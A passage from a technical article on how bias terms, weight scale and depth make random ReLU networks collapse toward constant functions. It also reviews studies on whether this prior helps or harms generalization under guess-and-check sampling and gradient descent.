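Let K be the variance of a unit's sum for one input, with the bias term included. In infinitely wide layers, the variance in the next layer is

K′ = σ_b² + σ_w²K/2

For two inputs x and y whose sums have variances K_x and K_y and correlation cos θ, the covariance in the next layer is

C′ = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) · √(K_x K_y) · R(θ), with R(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

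R(θ) is the new cosine from the rule without bias terms. Dividing C′ by √(K_x′K_y′) gives the new correlation.

A bias term acts like a weight on an extra unit whose output is constant. If the representations of two inputs include this unit, θ_L is still the angle between them, and the inputs still get different outputs with probability θ_L/π.

Inputs in {−1,1}^n all have the same length, so K is the same for every input and starts at σ_w² + σ_b². If s = σ_b²/K′ is the share of the new variance that comes from the bias terms, the two recursions combine into

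1 − cos θ′ = (1 − s) · (1 − R(θ))

Therefore, in each layer, the ReLU removes part of the gap between the correlation and 1, and the bias terms then remove a share s of what remains. De Palma and colleagues use the same recursions to prove that no layer lowers the correlation between inputs of equal length, with or without bias terms.

The fraction that the ReLU removes goes to zero as the angle closes, but the bias terms remove the same fraction at every angle.

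### Four cases

Without bias terms, s = 0 and θ_L ≈ 3π/L, as before.

With bias terms and σ_w² below 2, the variance settles at σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2), so the share s settles at 1 − σ_w²/2. Each layer then eventually multiplies the gap by σ_w²/2 and the angle by the square root of that. Hayou and colleagues describe this exponential convergence. In their plots of random ReLU networks in this regime, with 20 layers of 300 units, the outputs are almost constant over a square of two-dimensional inputs.

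At σ_w² = 2, each layer adds σ_b² to the variance, which therefore grows in proportion to depth. The share s falls to about 1/L. For small angles, one layer then gives

1/θ′ ≈ (1/θ) · (1 + 1/(2L)) + 1/(3π)

If 1/θ grows as cL, this requires c = c/2 + 1/(3π), so c = 2/(3π) and θ_L ≈ 3π/(2L), half the angle without bias terms. The formula becomes accurate slowly because the leading correction falls only as 1/√L. For neighbors in {−1,1}^7 with σ_b = 1, the angle after 100 layers is about 2 degrees, while the formula gives 2.7.

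Above σ_w² = 2, the variance grows exponentially with depth and s shrinks at the same rate. The bias terms reduce the angle in the early layers, but only by a finite factor in total. After that, only the ReLU affects the angle, and the rate returns to 3π/L.

| Bias terms | Weight scale σ_w² | Variance of the sums | Angle at great depth | Influence of the starting angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Does not matter | 3π/L | Fades as 1/L |
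| σ_b > 0 | Below 2 | Settles | Shrinks by a factor of √(σ_w²/2) per layer | Persists |
| σ_b > 0 | Exactly 2 | Grows linearly | 3π/(2L) | Fades as 1/√L |
| σ_b > 0 | Above 2 | Grows exponentially | 3π/L | Fades as 1/L |

The last column concerns the relative difference between pairs that start at different angles. Without bias terms, depth makes all inputs almost equally far apart. With bias terms and σ_w² below 2, this effect stops partway because the angles soon become so small that the ReLU's contribution is negligible, and the bias terms shrink every gap by the same factor, preserving their ratios.

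In all four cases the correlation goes to 1. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) reports the same result for every weight and bias scale, so ReLU networks with independent weights have no chaotic phase. One does appear if the weights are anti-correlated. A unit's incoming weights then tend to sum to nearly zero, which cancels part of the positive average that all ReLU representations share.

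For a typical network of finite width, the dividing line is slightly above 2. In Caesar's calculation, it is near 2·exp(5/(2N)) for width N, which is about 2.08 at width 64. The difference from 2 matters only when the depth is comparable to the width.

### Four layers with and without bias terms

One example is a network with σ_w = σ_b = 1 and two neighboring inputs in {−1,1}^7. Mingard and colleagues used these scales when they compared randomly sampled networks with trained ones.

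The first layer's variance is 1 + 1 = 2, and the next is 1 + 2/2 = 2, so the variance is the same in every layer. The bias terms always supply half of it, and the rule becomes cos θ′ = (1 + R(θ))/2. The calculation runs as follows:

- L = 0: cos θ_0 = (5/7 + 1)/2 = 0.8571, so θ_0 = 31.0°.
- L = 1: R = 0.8735, cos θ_1 = 0.9367, and θ_1 = 20.5°.
- L = 2: R = 0.9415, cos θ_2 = 0.9708, and θ_2 = 13.9°.
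- L = 3: R = 0.9723, cos θ_3 = 0.9861, and θ_3 = 9.6°.
- L = 4: R = 0.9866, cos θ_4 = 0.9933, and θ_4 = 6.6°.

Over these layers the gap 1 − cos θ shrinks by factors of 0.44, 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48, approaching the predicted σ_w²/2 = 0.5. Multiplying each angle (in radians) by 7/π gives the average sensitivity. The last column of the table adds the same bias terms to a network with σ_w² = 2:

| Hidden layers L | No bias terms | σ_w² = 1, σ_b = 1 | σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 1 |
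|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

With σ_w = σ_b = 1, four layers reduce the average sensitivity to 0.26, while networks without bias terms need 64 layers to reach that value. By the earlier estimate from the spread of the final sums, about three quarters of the four-layer networks compute constant functions. Networks without bias terms need over 40 layers to reach that share.

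Bias terms speed up the collapse to constant functions, but the functions that remain non-constant keep more of their structure than those of a very deep network without bias terms. With σ_w = σ_b = 1, neighboring strings get different outputs 61 percent as often as orthogonal ones after four layers, and this ratio levels off at about 62 percent as depth grows. Without bias terms, it approaches 100 percent.

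Bias terms matter even more for long inputs. With 10,000 input bits and ten hidden layers, the average sensitivity is 62 without bias terms and about 1.4 with σ_w = σ_b = 1.

The distance to the nearest string with a different output also grows. In De Palma and colleagues' formula, this distance is proportional to 1/√F′(1), where F′(1) is the product of all the layers' slopes. With σ_w = σ_b = 1, every layer's slope, including the output layer's, is 1/2 instead of 1, so F′(1) = 2^(−(L+1)). For 1,000-bit strings and four hidden layers, the distance rises from about 5 bit flips to about 27.

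### When bias terms push inputs apart

Mingard and colleagues proved that each added ReLU layer lowers the expected class-balance entropy. When the bias terms are small, this holds only after enough layers, because bias terms can separate inputs of unequal length.

Without bias terms, an input x and its double, 2x, have parallel representations in every layer, so they always get the same output. A bias term in effect adds the same extra entry to both inputs, so the extended vectors (x, 1) and (2x, 1) point in different directions.

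If σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0.1 and the squared entries of x average 1, the recursions give these angles:

| Hidden layers L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between x and 2x | 2.8° | 4.9° | 7.2° | 13.4° | 18.4° | 18.5° | 16.6° |

At this weight scale, each layer halves the variance that comes from the input, while the bias terms keep their size. The bias terms therefore increasingly change the direction of both representations, especially the shorter one. Once they make up most of both vectors, the lengths become nearly equal and the angle between the vectors shrinks exponentially. For a dataset containing only these two inputs, the expected class-balance entropy is θ_L/π bits, so it rises with the angle over the first seven layers.

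The theorem gives σ_b > 1 as a sufficient condition for avoiding the exception, but that condition cannot be sufficient for every set of inputs. Whether the exception occurs depends on the size of the bias terms relative to the signal, because multiplying the inputs and all bias terms by the same positive constant leaves the function unchanged. If that constant is 20, the example has σ_b = 2, and the angle still grows for seven layers. The error seems to lie in the proof's expression for the ratio of successive correlations, which changes under this rescaling even though the correlations do not.

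The exception never applies to {−1,1}^n, where all inputs have the same length. It can apply to {0,1}^n if σ_w² is below 2 and the bias terms are so small that the representations become nearly parallel before the bias terms have much influence.

### Bias terms in a single threshold unit

Mingard and colleagues also sampled threshold units on {0,1}^7 with weights of variance 1 and a bias term of varying size. Without a bias term, the constant function 0 has probability 1/128. Adding a tiny bias term halves this probability to 1/256, and larger bias terms raise it toward 1/2.

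The initial dip comes from the all-zero string. Its weighted sum is zero, so even the smallest bias term determines its output, which is now 1 half the time. The outputs for the other 127 strings almost never change. Half of the units that used to compute the constant function 0 therefore have T = 1 instead. The constant function 1, which was impossible without a bias term, now has a probability of 1/256, so the two constant functions together still have a probability of 1/128.

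T is 0 only when the bias term is negative and larger in size than the sum of the positive weights. With seven weights of variance 1, this sum averages 2.8, so the probability that T = 0 is about 20 percent when the bias term has a standard deviation of 3 and about 39 percent when the standard deviation is 10.

A bias term also increases the number of functions of seven bits that a threshold unit can compute, from about 0.4 billion, which Mingard and colleagues extrapolated from their samples, to about 8.4 billion. But a large enough bias term puts almost all of the probability on the two constant functions, so the larger range does not make the prior more even.

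On {−1,1}^7, a threshold unit without a bias term always has T = 64. Mingard and colleagues sampled 10 million units with bias terms and found that the preference for unbalanced functions returned as the bias scale rose. The earlier model with one shared Gaussian number explains why. Two typical strings are nearly orthogonal, so the correlation between their sums is about σ_b²/(σ_w² + σ_b²). When σ_b = σ_w, this correlation reaches 1/2, the point at which the distribution of T changes from humped to U-shaped.

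### Output bias terms and hidden bias terms

A threshold unit has only one bias term, which shifts the threshold by the same amount for every input. The bias term in a deep network's output unit does the same, so it affects how many hidden representations fall on each side of the threshold but does not change the representations. Bias terms in hidden layers do change the representations, and later layers take these changed representations as input.

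The table shows the average sensitivity of networks with four hidden layers on {−1,1}^7, with σ_b = 1 for whichever bias terms are present:

| Bias terms | σ_w² = 2 | σ_w² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Output unit only | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Hidden layers only | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| All layers | 0.73 | 0.26 |

At σ_w² = 2, the signal keeps its size, and the output bias term has a modest effect, supplying a third of the final sum's variance at any depth. At σ_w² = 1, four ReLU layers without bias terms reduce the signal's variance to 1/16. The output bias term is then so much larger than the signal that it alone usually determines the output for every input.

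Mozeika and colleagues use a constant input entry, which gives bias terms to the first layer only. This changes the starting angles but not the angle rule in later layers, so the rate at great depth is still 3π/L.

A random output bias term favors zeros and ones equally, but adding a constant to it makes one of them more likely. Mingard and colleagues added such a constant in preliminary experiments on data with one rare class, so that networks would start out favoring one output. In a wide network of any depth, adding one standard deviation of the final sum gives each output an 84 percent probability of being 1. In the deep limit, 84 percent of the networks then compute the constant function 1 and the other 16 percent compute the constant function 0.

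### The default settings in PyTorch

According to the PyTorch documentation, the library's standard fully connected layer draws weights and biases uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m, where m is the number of incoming units. This distribution has variance 1/(3m), so the weight scale is σ_w² = 1/3 and the bias scale is σ_b² = 1/(3m).

The weights have a smaller scale than He scaling requires, even though the source code sets them with a function named after Kaiming He, for whom He scaling is also named. That function divides the usual factor of 2 by 1 + a², where a is an adjustable parameter. A comment in Debian's copy of the PyTorch source file *linear.py* explains that setting a = √5 produces the uniform distribution above. The factor is then 2/6 = 1/3, a sixth of its usual value.

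The default therefore falls under the case with bias terms and σ_w² below 2, where the angle shrinks exponentially. Eventually, each layer shrinks the gap between the correlation and 1 to a sixth of its size, which shrinks the angle by 59 percent.

This rate applies only once the signal has shrunk to about the size of the bias terms, which are small in wide layers. Each layer divides the signal's variance by 6, so this takes about log₆ N layers at width N. That is two or three layers at width 64 and about four at width 1,000.

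For a network with seven inputs in {−1,1}^7 and four hidden layers of 64 units, the bias terms supply these shares of the variance:

| Layer | First hidden | Second hidden | Third hidden | Fourth hidden | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from bias terms | 12% | 8% | 31% | 65% | 80% |

The average sensitivity of this network is roughly 0.2, compared with 1.25 without bias terms. The value is approximate because the Gaussian formulas do not fit uniform bias terms exactly. With a Gaussian output bias term of the same variance instead of the uniform one, it would be 0.26.

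For a fixed number of layers, widening a network with default settings makes it more like one without bias terms, because the bias scale in every layer after the first falls as 1/N. At a fixed width, adding layers has the opposite effect. Two networks with the same default settings can therefore respond very differently to added depth if only one has many more than log₆ N layers.

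## Whether the pull toward constant functions helps or harms learning

Mozeika and colleagues interpret the collapse toward constant functions by describing random deep ReLU networks as a prior that restricts learning to a smaller set of functions. They suggest that this restriction may explain why such networks predict well on inputs outside the training data. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues made a related suggestion about the preference for simple functions in general. They expect real data to be structured enough for simple functions to describe them. Neither paper tests whether the collapse itself improves predictions.

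The opposing view is that the collapse makes the prior degenerate. A constant function cannot fit data with both labels, so a prior that puts almost all its probability on the two constants seems useless for learning. The 2019 paper itself describes deep tanh networks as degenerate, "either by becoming unbiased, or too biased".

PAC-Bayes bounds express the favorable view mathematically. They limit a learner's error on new inputs using the prior probability P(S) that a random network fits the training set S. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the error is at most about ln(1/P(S))/m for m training examples, so a prior that favors the target lowers this upper bound.

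If all functions are equally likely, the probability P(S) that a random function fits all m training labels is 2^(−m), and the bound on the error is ln 2, or 69 percent, which is worse than guessing. If that probability is one in a million for 64 training examples, the bound is 22 percent.

### Data with both labels rule out the constants

Guess and check samples random networks and keeps only those that fit the training data. If the data contain both labels, it rejects every constant function. The functions that remain keep their relative probabilities, so the predictions are the same as if the prior had excluded constant functions.

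The constant functions therefore increase the number of draws needed but don't reduce accuracy. At 128 layers, about 10 percent of very wide ReLU networks on seven bits are not constant, so guess and check needs ten times as many draws as it would with the constants removed. At 1,000 layers it needs about 70 times as many. The PAC-Bayes bound hardly changes. A tenfold drop in P(S) adds ln 10 to the numerator, which raises the bound by 3.6 percentage points for 64 examples. A 70-fold drop raises it by 6.6 points.

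Constant functions affect predictions when every training example has the same label. The constant with that label then fits the data, and most random deep networks that fit the data compute it. This helps if the other label is rare. For example, if the target is 1 on only one of 128 strings and that string is not among the 64 training examples, the constant function 0 is right on 63 of the 64 remaining strings.

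The objection that constant functions cannot fit the data is correct, but it has little bearing on accuracy, which depends on how depth changes the relative probabilities of the non-constant functions. In the earlier analysis of the ones count, these functions lost their structure in very deep networks without bias terms, which suggests a more serious problem.

### What a very deep network predicts

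Gaussian-process regression makes this problem precise by averaging over all infinitely wide random networks whose final sums match the training labels of −1 and 1. Its prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of those labels, with weights that depend only on the correlations between inputs.

After many layers, every pair of inputs has nearly the same correlation, 1 − ε, with ε ≈ 9π²/(2L²). The correlation matrix of the m training inputs is then approximately

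K ≈ (1 − ε) · (matrix of ones) + ε · (identity matrix)

The new input has the correlation 1 − ε with every training input. The vector of weights, multiplied by K, must equal the vector of these correlations. By symmetry, every training label gets the same weight w, so

w · [m(1 − ε) + ε] = 1 − ε

As ε goes to zero, w goes to 1/m, so the prediction at every new input approaches the average training label. If the two labels are equally common, this average is zero and the prediction favors neither label.

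At finite depth, some information about similarity remains. Each pair's angle follows 1/θ_L ≈ c + L/(3π), where c depends on the starting angle and is larger for inputs that start closer together. (Smaller terms that are nearly the same for all pairs do not affect the argument.) Squaring the angle gives

ε for a given pair ≈ (9π²/(2L²)) · (1 − 6πc/L)

The matrix therefore has a part of size about 1 that is the same for all inputs, an identity part of order 1/L², and a part of order 1/L³ that depends on which inputs are similar. When the labels are balanced, they add up to zero, so the largest part contributes nothing to leading order. That leaves the identity part, which treats all inputs as unrelated, and the similarity part, which is smaller by a factor of order 1/L.

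Working this out to leading order for balanced labels gives

prediction at x ≈ (6π/L) · Σ yᵢ c(x, xᵢ) + a constant

where yᵢ is the label of training input xᵢ. The prediction is a vote in which training inputs that started closer to x count for more. The differences between new inputs shrink as 1/L, but their order can remain correct. A classifier that averages over many networks could therefore still work at a depth where most individual networks predict little better than chance.

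Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, derived the same ε for ReLU networks with He scaling. They studied how depth affects predictions, both in this kind of regression and in gradient descent on infinitely wide networks, which is governed by a related matrix called the neural tangent kernel. For ReLU networks with He scaling, the input-dependent part of the prediction again shrinks as 1/L when the labels are balanced.

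In the neural tangent kernel, the off-diagonal entries approach one quarter of the diagonal entries. The same calculation as above then gives each label a weight of 1/(m + 3), so with m = 16 training examples, gradient descent in a very deep network would predict 84 percent of the average label everywhere.

Xiao and colleagues use the slow 1/L decay to explain why, in earlier experiments, networks with thousands of layers could still generalize when their weight scale was at the critical value.

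### Two ways to be nearly constant

Bias terms change this result. With a weight scale below He scaling, they preserve the ratios between the gaps that separate the correlations from 1, so the part of the matrix that records similarity stays comparable in size to the identity part. Xiao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for smooth activation functions in the ordered regime, where the prediction still depends on the data in the limit of infinite depth. (Such networks are hard to train by gradient descent.)

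A calculation on {−1,1}^7 shows how much this matters. Suppose a learner knows the correct labels of 127 strings and uses Gaussian-process regression to predict the last one. Let the target be a product of d chosen input bits. For d = 1 it copies a bit, for d = 2 it is the exclusive-or of two bits (XOR) up to a swap of the labels, and for d = 7 it is parity, again up to such a swap. Each product of d bits is an eigenvector of the full correlation matrix, with an eigenvalue λ_d that measures how much of the final sum's variance lies along that product. If y is the correct label, the prediction is

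y · (1 − A/λ_d)

where A is the harmonic mean of all 128 eigenvalues. The prediction has the right sign if λ_d is above A.

The table gives the factor that multiplies the correct label. A factor of 1 means the prediction is perfect, 0 means it carries no information about the label, and a negative factor means it has the wrong sign.

| Network | Average sensitivity | Copy one bit | XOR of two bits | Parity of seven bits |
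|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers | 1.45 | 0.99 | 0.95 | −4.3 |
| 10 hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 | −1.5 |
| 64 hidden layers | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.26 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 hidden layers | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 4 hidden layers, σ_w = σ_b = 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −3.2 |

The first four networks have no bias terms. The 64-layer network and the four-layer network with bias terms have the same average sensitivity, and roughly 80 percent of the former and three quarters of the latter are constant. Yet the four-layer network predicts a copied bit almost perfectly, while the 64-layer network gives a much weaker prediction. Average sensitivity and the share of constant networks therefore do not determine how well a prior supports learning.

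These figures are for an average over networks whose final sums equal exactly −1 or 1 on the training strings. Guess and check requires only the correct signs, so its individual networks are less reliable than this average.

### Which targets gain and which lose

The learner fails on parity at every depth in the table. With two hidden layers, it predicts the wrong label for the missing string even when trained on the correct labels of the other 127, whichever string is missing. The seven strings that differ from the missing one in a single bit all have the opposite parity, so a prior that favors similar outputs for similar inputs pushes the prediction toward the wrong label. More depth brings the prediction closer to zero, but only because the network stops distinguishing near strings from far ones.

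No prior can avoid all such failures. The factors for all 128 products of bits, including the constant one, sum to zero at every depth because A is the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues, so better predictions for some products require worse predictions for others. This is a small example of the "no free lunch" theorems that Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite, under which all learners do equally badly on average over all possible targets.

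The pull toward constant functions can still help with unbalanced targets in the deep limit, where similarity no longer distinguishes inputs. In the earlier model with one shared Gaussian number and independent noise, a network that fits the training data outputs 1 on a new input with probability close to the share of ones in the data. If 10 percent of the labels are ones, such a network is right about 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The average over many such networks always predicts the more common label and is right 90 percent of the time. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely is right 50 percent of the time.

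The prior probability of the training data shows the same contrast. For 16 training examples, a uniformly random function matches any given set of labels with probability 2^(−16), or about 1.5 × 10^−5. The shared-number model gives these probabilities for a network with 100 layers:

| Labels of the 16 examples | Uniformly random function | 100 ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of one kind, 1 of the other | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 7 × 10^−4 |
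| 8 of each kind | 1.5 × 10^−5 | 3 × 10^−7 |

The deep prior makes the unbalanced data nearly 50 times more likely than a uniform prior does, and the balanced data about 50 times less likely. By the PAC-Bayes argument, the deep prior helps learning on the unbalanced data and hurts it on the balanced data, even if the balanced target is as simple as copying one bit.

In preliminary experiments from 2019, Mingard and colleagues used their shifted output bias term to test whether matching the prior to the balance of labels in the data helps. They trained networks to separate one class of handwritten characters from all the others, using 100 MNIST digits or 500 characters from EMNIST, which has 47 classes. Shifts toward the common label gave higher test accuracy. For fully connected networks on MNIST, accuracy peaked when the average share of each label in the random networks was close to the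 true share. The other combinations of network and dataset had no clear peak of this kind, and the results for recognizing the rare class were less consistent.

These experiments changed the balance of the prior directly, without changing depth. They support the claim that a preference for unbalanced functions can help on unbalanced data, but a shifted bias term creates that preference without removing information about which inputs are similar.

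### How strong the preference should be

Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the preference for simple functions while keeping the architecture fixed. They used tanh networks because the weight scale strongly affects this preference in them but hardly changes it in ReLU networks. Each network had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They trained it on 64 of the 128 input strings with a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target.

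They measured complexity by how well a function's truth table compresses. At σ_w = 1, the tanh network's prior resembled a ReLU network's, and the trained networks predicted simple targets well. At σ_w = 8, where the preference for simple functions is weaker, the error on simple targets was much higher. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex ones.

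Even with the weaker preference at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as an average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At σ_w = 1, the probability of individual functions falls fast enough with complexity to cancel this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. At σ_w = 8, the probability falls too slowly to cancel it, so most random networks compute complex functions.

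This result supports the view that a preference for simplicity helps learning, but it does not extend to the collapse at great depth. The successful prior spreads its probability over functions of many levels of complexity, unlike the prior of a very deep ReLU network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues say they could not make the preference for simplicity much stronger than in their σ_w = 1 networks, so their experiments did not test priors that favor constant functions too strongly. They do warn that too strong a preference for simplicity can keep a network from learning complex functions.

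They also varied depth in fully connected tanh networks with layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. More layers and larger weights pushed the networks further into the chaotic regime and raised the test error. Xiao and colleagues found an extreme case in convolutional networks. Deep in the chaotic regime, these networks fitted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly but classified only about 10 percent of new ones correctly, which is chance level for ten classes.

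Chaotic tanh layers push similar inputs apart, unlike ReLU layers, which pull them together. But in both kinds of network, the angle between two inputs ends up nearly the same for almost all pairs, so the network loses the information about which training examples resemble a new input. Depth can therefore harm generalization by making functions either more complex or more constant.

The best strength of the preference for simple functions also varies between tasks for large trained models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted this strength in versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They changed the smoothness of the activation function in some versions and the scale of the normalization layers in others, but did not vary depth. Versions with a stronger preference did better on images unlike the training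 data, while more complex models better withstood small image changes designed to fool them.

### Guess and check on small image tasks

Peleg and Hein (2024) test the effect of depth most directly in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, where they compare guess and check with SGD on the same architectures and training images. If depth affects both methods in the same way, the architecture is the likely cause, but if it affects only SGD, the training method is more likely.

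The compute needed for guess and check grows quickly with the size of the training set, so they used tasks with two classes and few examples. They trained on up to 32 MNIST images, such as zeros against sevens or threes against fives, and on up to 24 CIFAR-10 photographs, such as birds against ships. The training images were split evenly between the two classes. For every training set, they collected from each method 100 networks that fitted all the examples, then measured accuracy on all test images from the two classes. They repeated this with four different sets of training images.

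They tested three architectures:

- LeNet, an early convolutional network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers
- a fully connected network with five layers
- a small residual network, in which some connections skip over layers

To vary the depth of LeNet, they started from a version with about a third of the usual width and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer. The MNIST versions ranged from five layers and 4,753 parameters down to two layers and 198 parameters. They shortened the fully connected network in the same way.

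With guess and check, accuracy fell consistently as depth increased, for all three architectures and both datasets. With SGD, it either fell or stayed the same. SGD accuracy held steady in deeper versions of LeNet on the easy task of distinguishing zeros from sevens, but fell on distinguishing threes from fives and on the CIFAR-10 tasks. The pattern for zeros and sevens was the same with 128 training images. Because the two methods responded similarly to depth, Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture.

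Width had a different effect. Wider networks improved SGD's accuracy, but the accuracy of guess and check and the probability that a random network fitted the data stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. The two methods are far from equivalent. On zeros against sevens with 16 examples, SGD averaged 96.3 percent and guess and check about 83 percent. Running SGD from networks that guess and check had already found raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 95 percent.

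Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper random networks compute more complex functions. The collapse toward constants could also explain it, because their training sets had equal numbers of each class, and a prior that favors unbalanced functions makes such data less likely, as in the calculation for 16 examples. Peleg and Hein note that a preference for constant predictions can push the fitting probability below that of a random function when there are few examples.

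Both explanations may be partly right. After Peleg and Hein corrected for the size of the network's output, deeper networks also had smaller margins, meaning that the training and test images were closer to the boundary between the classes. This fits the earlier frequency analysis, in which depth makes the varying part of the final sum smaller and more irregular.

The results agree with the direction that the theory predicts for balanced tasks, but they don't show that shrinking angles are the cause. Removing a layer also changes the number of parameters, and removing a convolutional layer changes how the network processes images. LeNet and the fully connected network also have at most five layers, which is far from the deep limit.

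### More training data and one extra layer

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* extends the comparison to ten classes and up to 600 training images. Guess and check would be far too slow for this, so the study used the Wang–Landau sampling algorithm on networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. The algorithm moves randomly through the possible weights, steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and uses its visits to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination. The most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images is the value that random sampling would typically reach.

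The base network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. The deeper version had a second convolutional layer and almost the same number of parameters. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and training images | Random sampling, base | Random sampling, deeper | Gradient descent, base | Gradient descent, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 58.7% | 55.2% |
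| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 65.6% | 76.4% | 71.0% |

The extra layer improved random sampling in three cases and worsened it in the other three. Gradient descent and SGD both did worse with the extra layer in all six cases, although some of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, depth affected random sampling and gradient descent differently here, so the architecture's prior cannot fully explain why gradient descent did worse.

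The study attributes the disagreement about depth to the particular networks and datasets used. Its main finding is that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling shrank with more data, from 30 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600 for the base network on MNIST. The function prior therefore matters more as the training set grows, at least in networks with binary weights.

### Whether an intermediate depth is best

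An intermediate depth is plausibly best for learning, because a network without hidden layers can't compute many useful functions and a very deep one retains little information about which inputs are similar. Yang and Salman's calculations, in which each frequency has its own optimal depth, also suggest an intermediate optimum.

The calculation for seven bits has an optimal depth only in a weak sense, because XOR of two bits and copying a bit both favor the shallowest network that can represent them. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, so that target needs at least one hidden layer, and in the table the prediction gets worse with every further increase in depth. Copying a bit needs no hidden layer.

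None of the experiments found that an intermediate depth worked best. In Peleg and Hein's tests, guess and check did best with the shallowest networks, and additional layers did not improve SGD's results. The binary network experiments used only two depths, too few to locate an optimum. The tanh experiments used three, but adding layers mainly strengthened the networks' chaotic behavior.

All these tasks are small, and a shallow network can solve most of them reasonably well. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they point to the strong results of deep networks trained on plenty of data. They suspect that guess and check would also benefit from depth with that much data, but it would need too many draws for anyone to test this directly.

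## What training and network design do to the collapse

Gradient descent starts from a random network but may end with a very different function. Depth could affect the result by changing which functions training tends to find among those that fit the data, or by making the data harder to fit. Most practical networks contain components that plain fully connected networks lack, and several of these weaken or cancel the collapse.

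### Fitting the data without forgetting the start

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* measures how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its initial weights. The study trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer residual network, to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. It combined 25 weight scales, from σ_w = 0.1 to 2.5, with five training methods and five batch sizes, and ran each combination ten times. Its measure, initialization memory, is the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst weight scales.

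With SGD, a low learning rate (small training steps) and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Training accuracy was at least 99.5 percent at every scale, so the networks had fitted the data but were still affected by their initialization. More training hardly helped. With batches of 16, the gap in test accuracy was 22.8 points after 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and 21.9 points after 5,000, although the longer test had only one run per scale.

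Other training methods removed most or all of the gap at batch size 128:

| Training method | Gap in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight | 4.3 points |
| SGD, ten times the learning rate and a penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Well-tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 points |

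The last method, tested only at the smallest and largest scales, also gave the study's highest accuracy, 94.2 percent.

In a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes a² − b², so the final weights depend on the initial ones however long training lasts. A penalty on large weights shrinks this difference exponentially. The study therefore measures forgetting of the initial weights by the accumulated strength of such effects instead of by epochs. For the penalty, that strength is the coefficient times the sum of all learning rates. In ResNet-9, a value of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, and a value of 4.7 left a gap of less than one point.

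The study concludes that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from these regularizing effects, not from the random network. Its measure cannot establish this because it detects only differences between weight scales. If networks at every scale preferred simple functions equally throughout training, the measured gap would be zero.

The networks also use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's sums. Where it directly follows a layer, as in standard ResNets, multiplying that layer's weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. The networks therefore start with nearly the same prior over functions at every weight scale, but they learn at different speeds. Weights that are 25 times larger have gradients 25 times smaller, so the relative change from each SGD step is 625 times smaller. The gap probably reflects this difference in learning speed more than a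 difference in the prior.

### Distances between outputs after training

De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits in images of 784 black or white pixels. Average test accuracy was 98.8 percent. For random 784-bit strings, the nearest string with a different output was still close to 4.33 bit flips away, the distance that the paper's formula gives for untrained networks.

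Real images were farther from a change of output. In a separate set of 20 trained networks, the average distance was 10.5 flips for test images the networks classified correctly and 2.3 for those they misclassified.

De Palma and colleagues conclude that training preserves the scaling with input length. But they trained networks for only one input length, so the experiment confirms the distance at that length, not how it grows with length. Random strings also look nothing like digits, so the training images hardly constrain the networks' outputs on them. The result also depends on the task. De Palma and colleagues point out that a network trained to copy the last bit has a distance of one for every string. All the trained networks had two hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether training preserves the effect of depth.

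### Poor generalization or slow training

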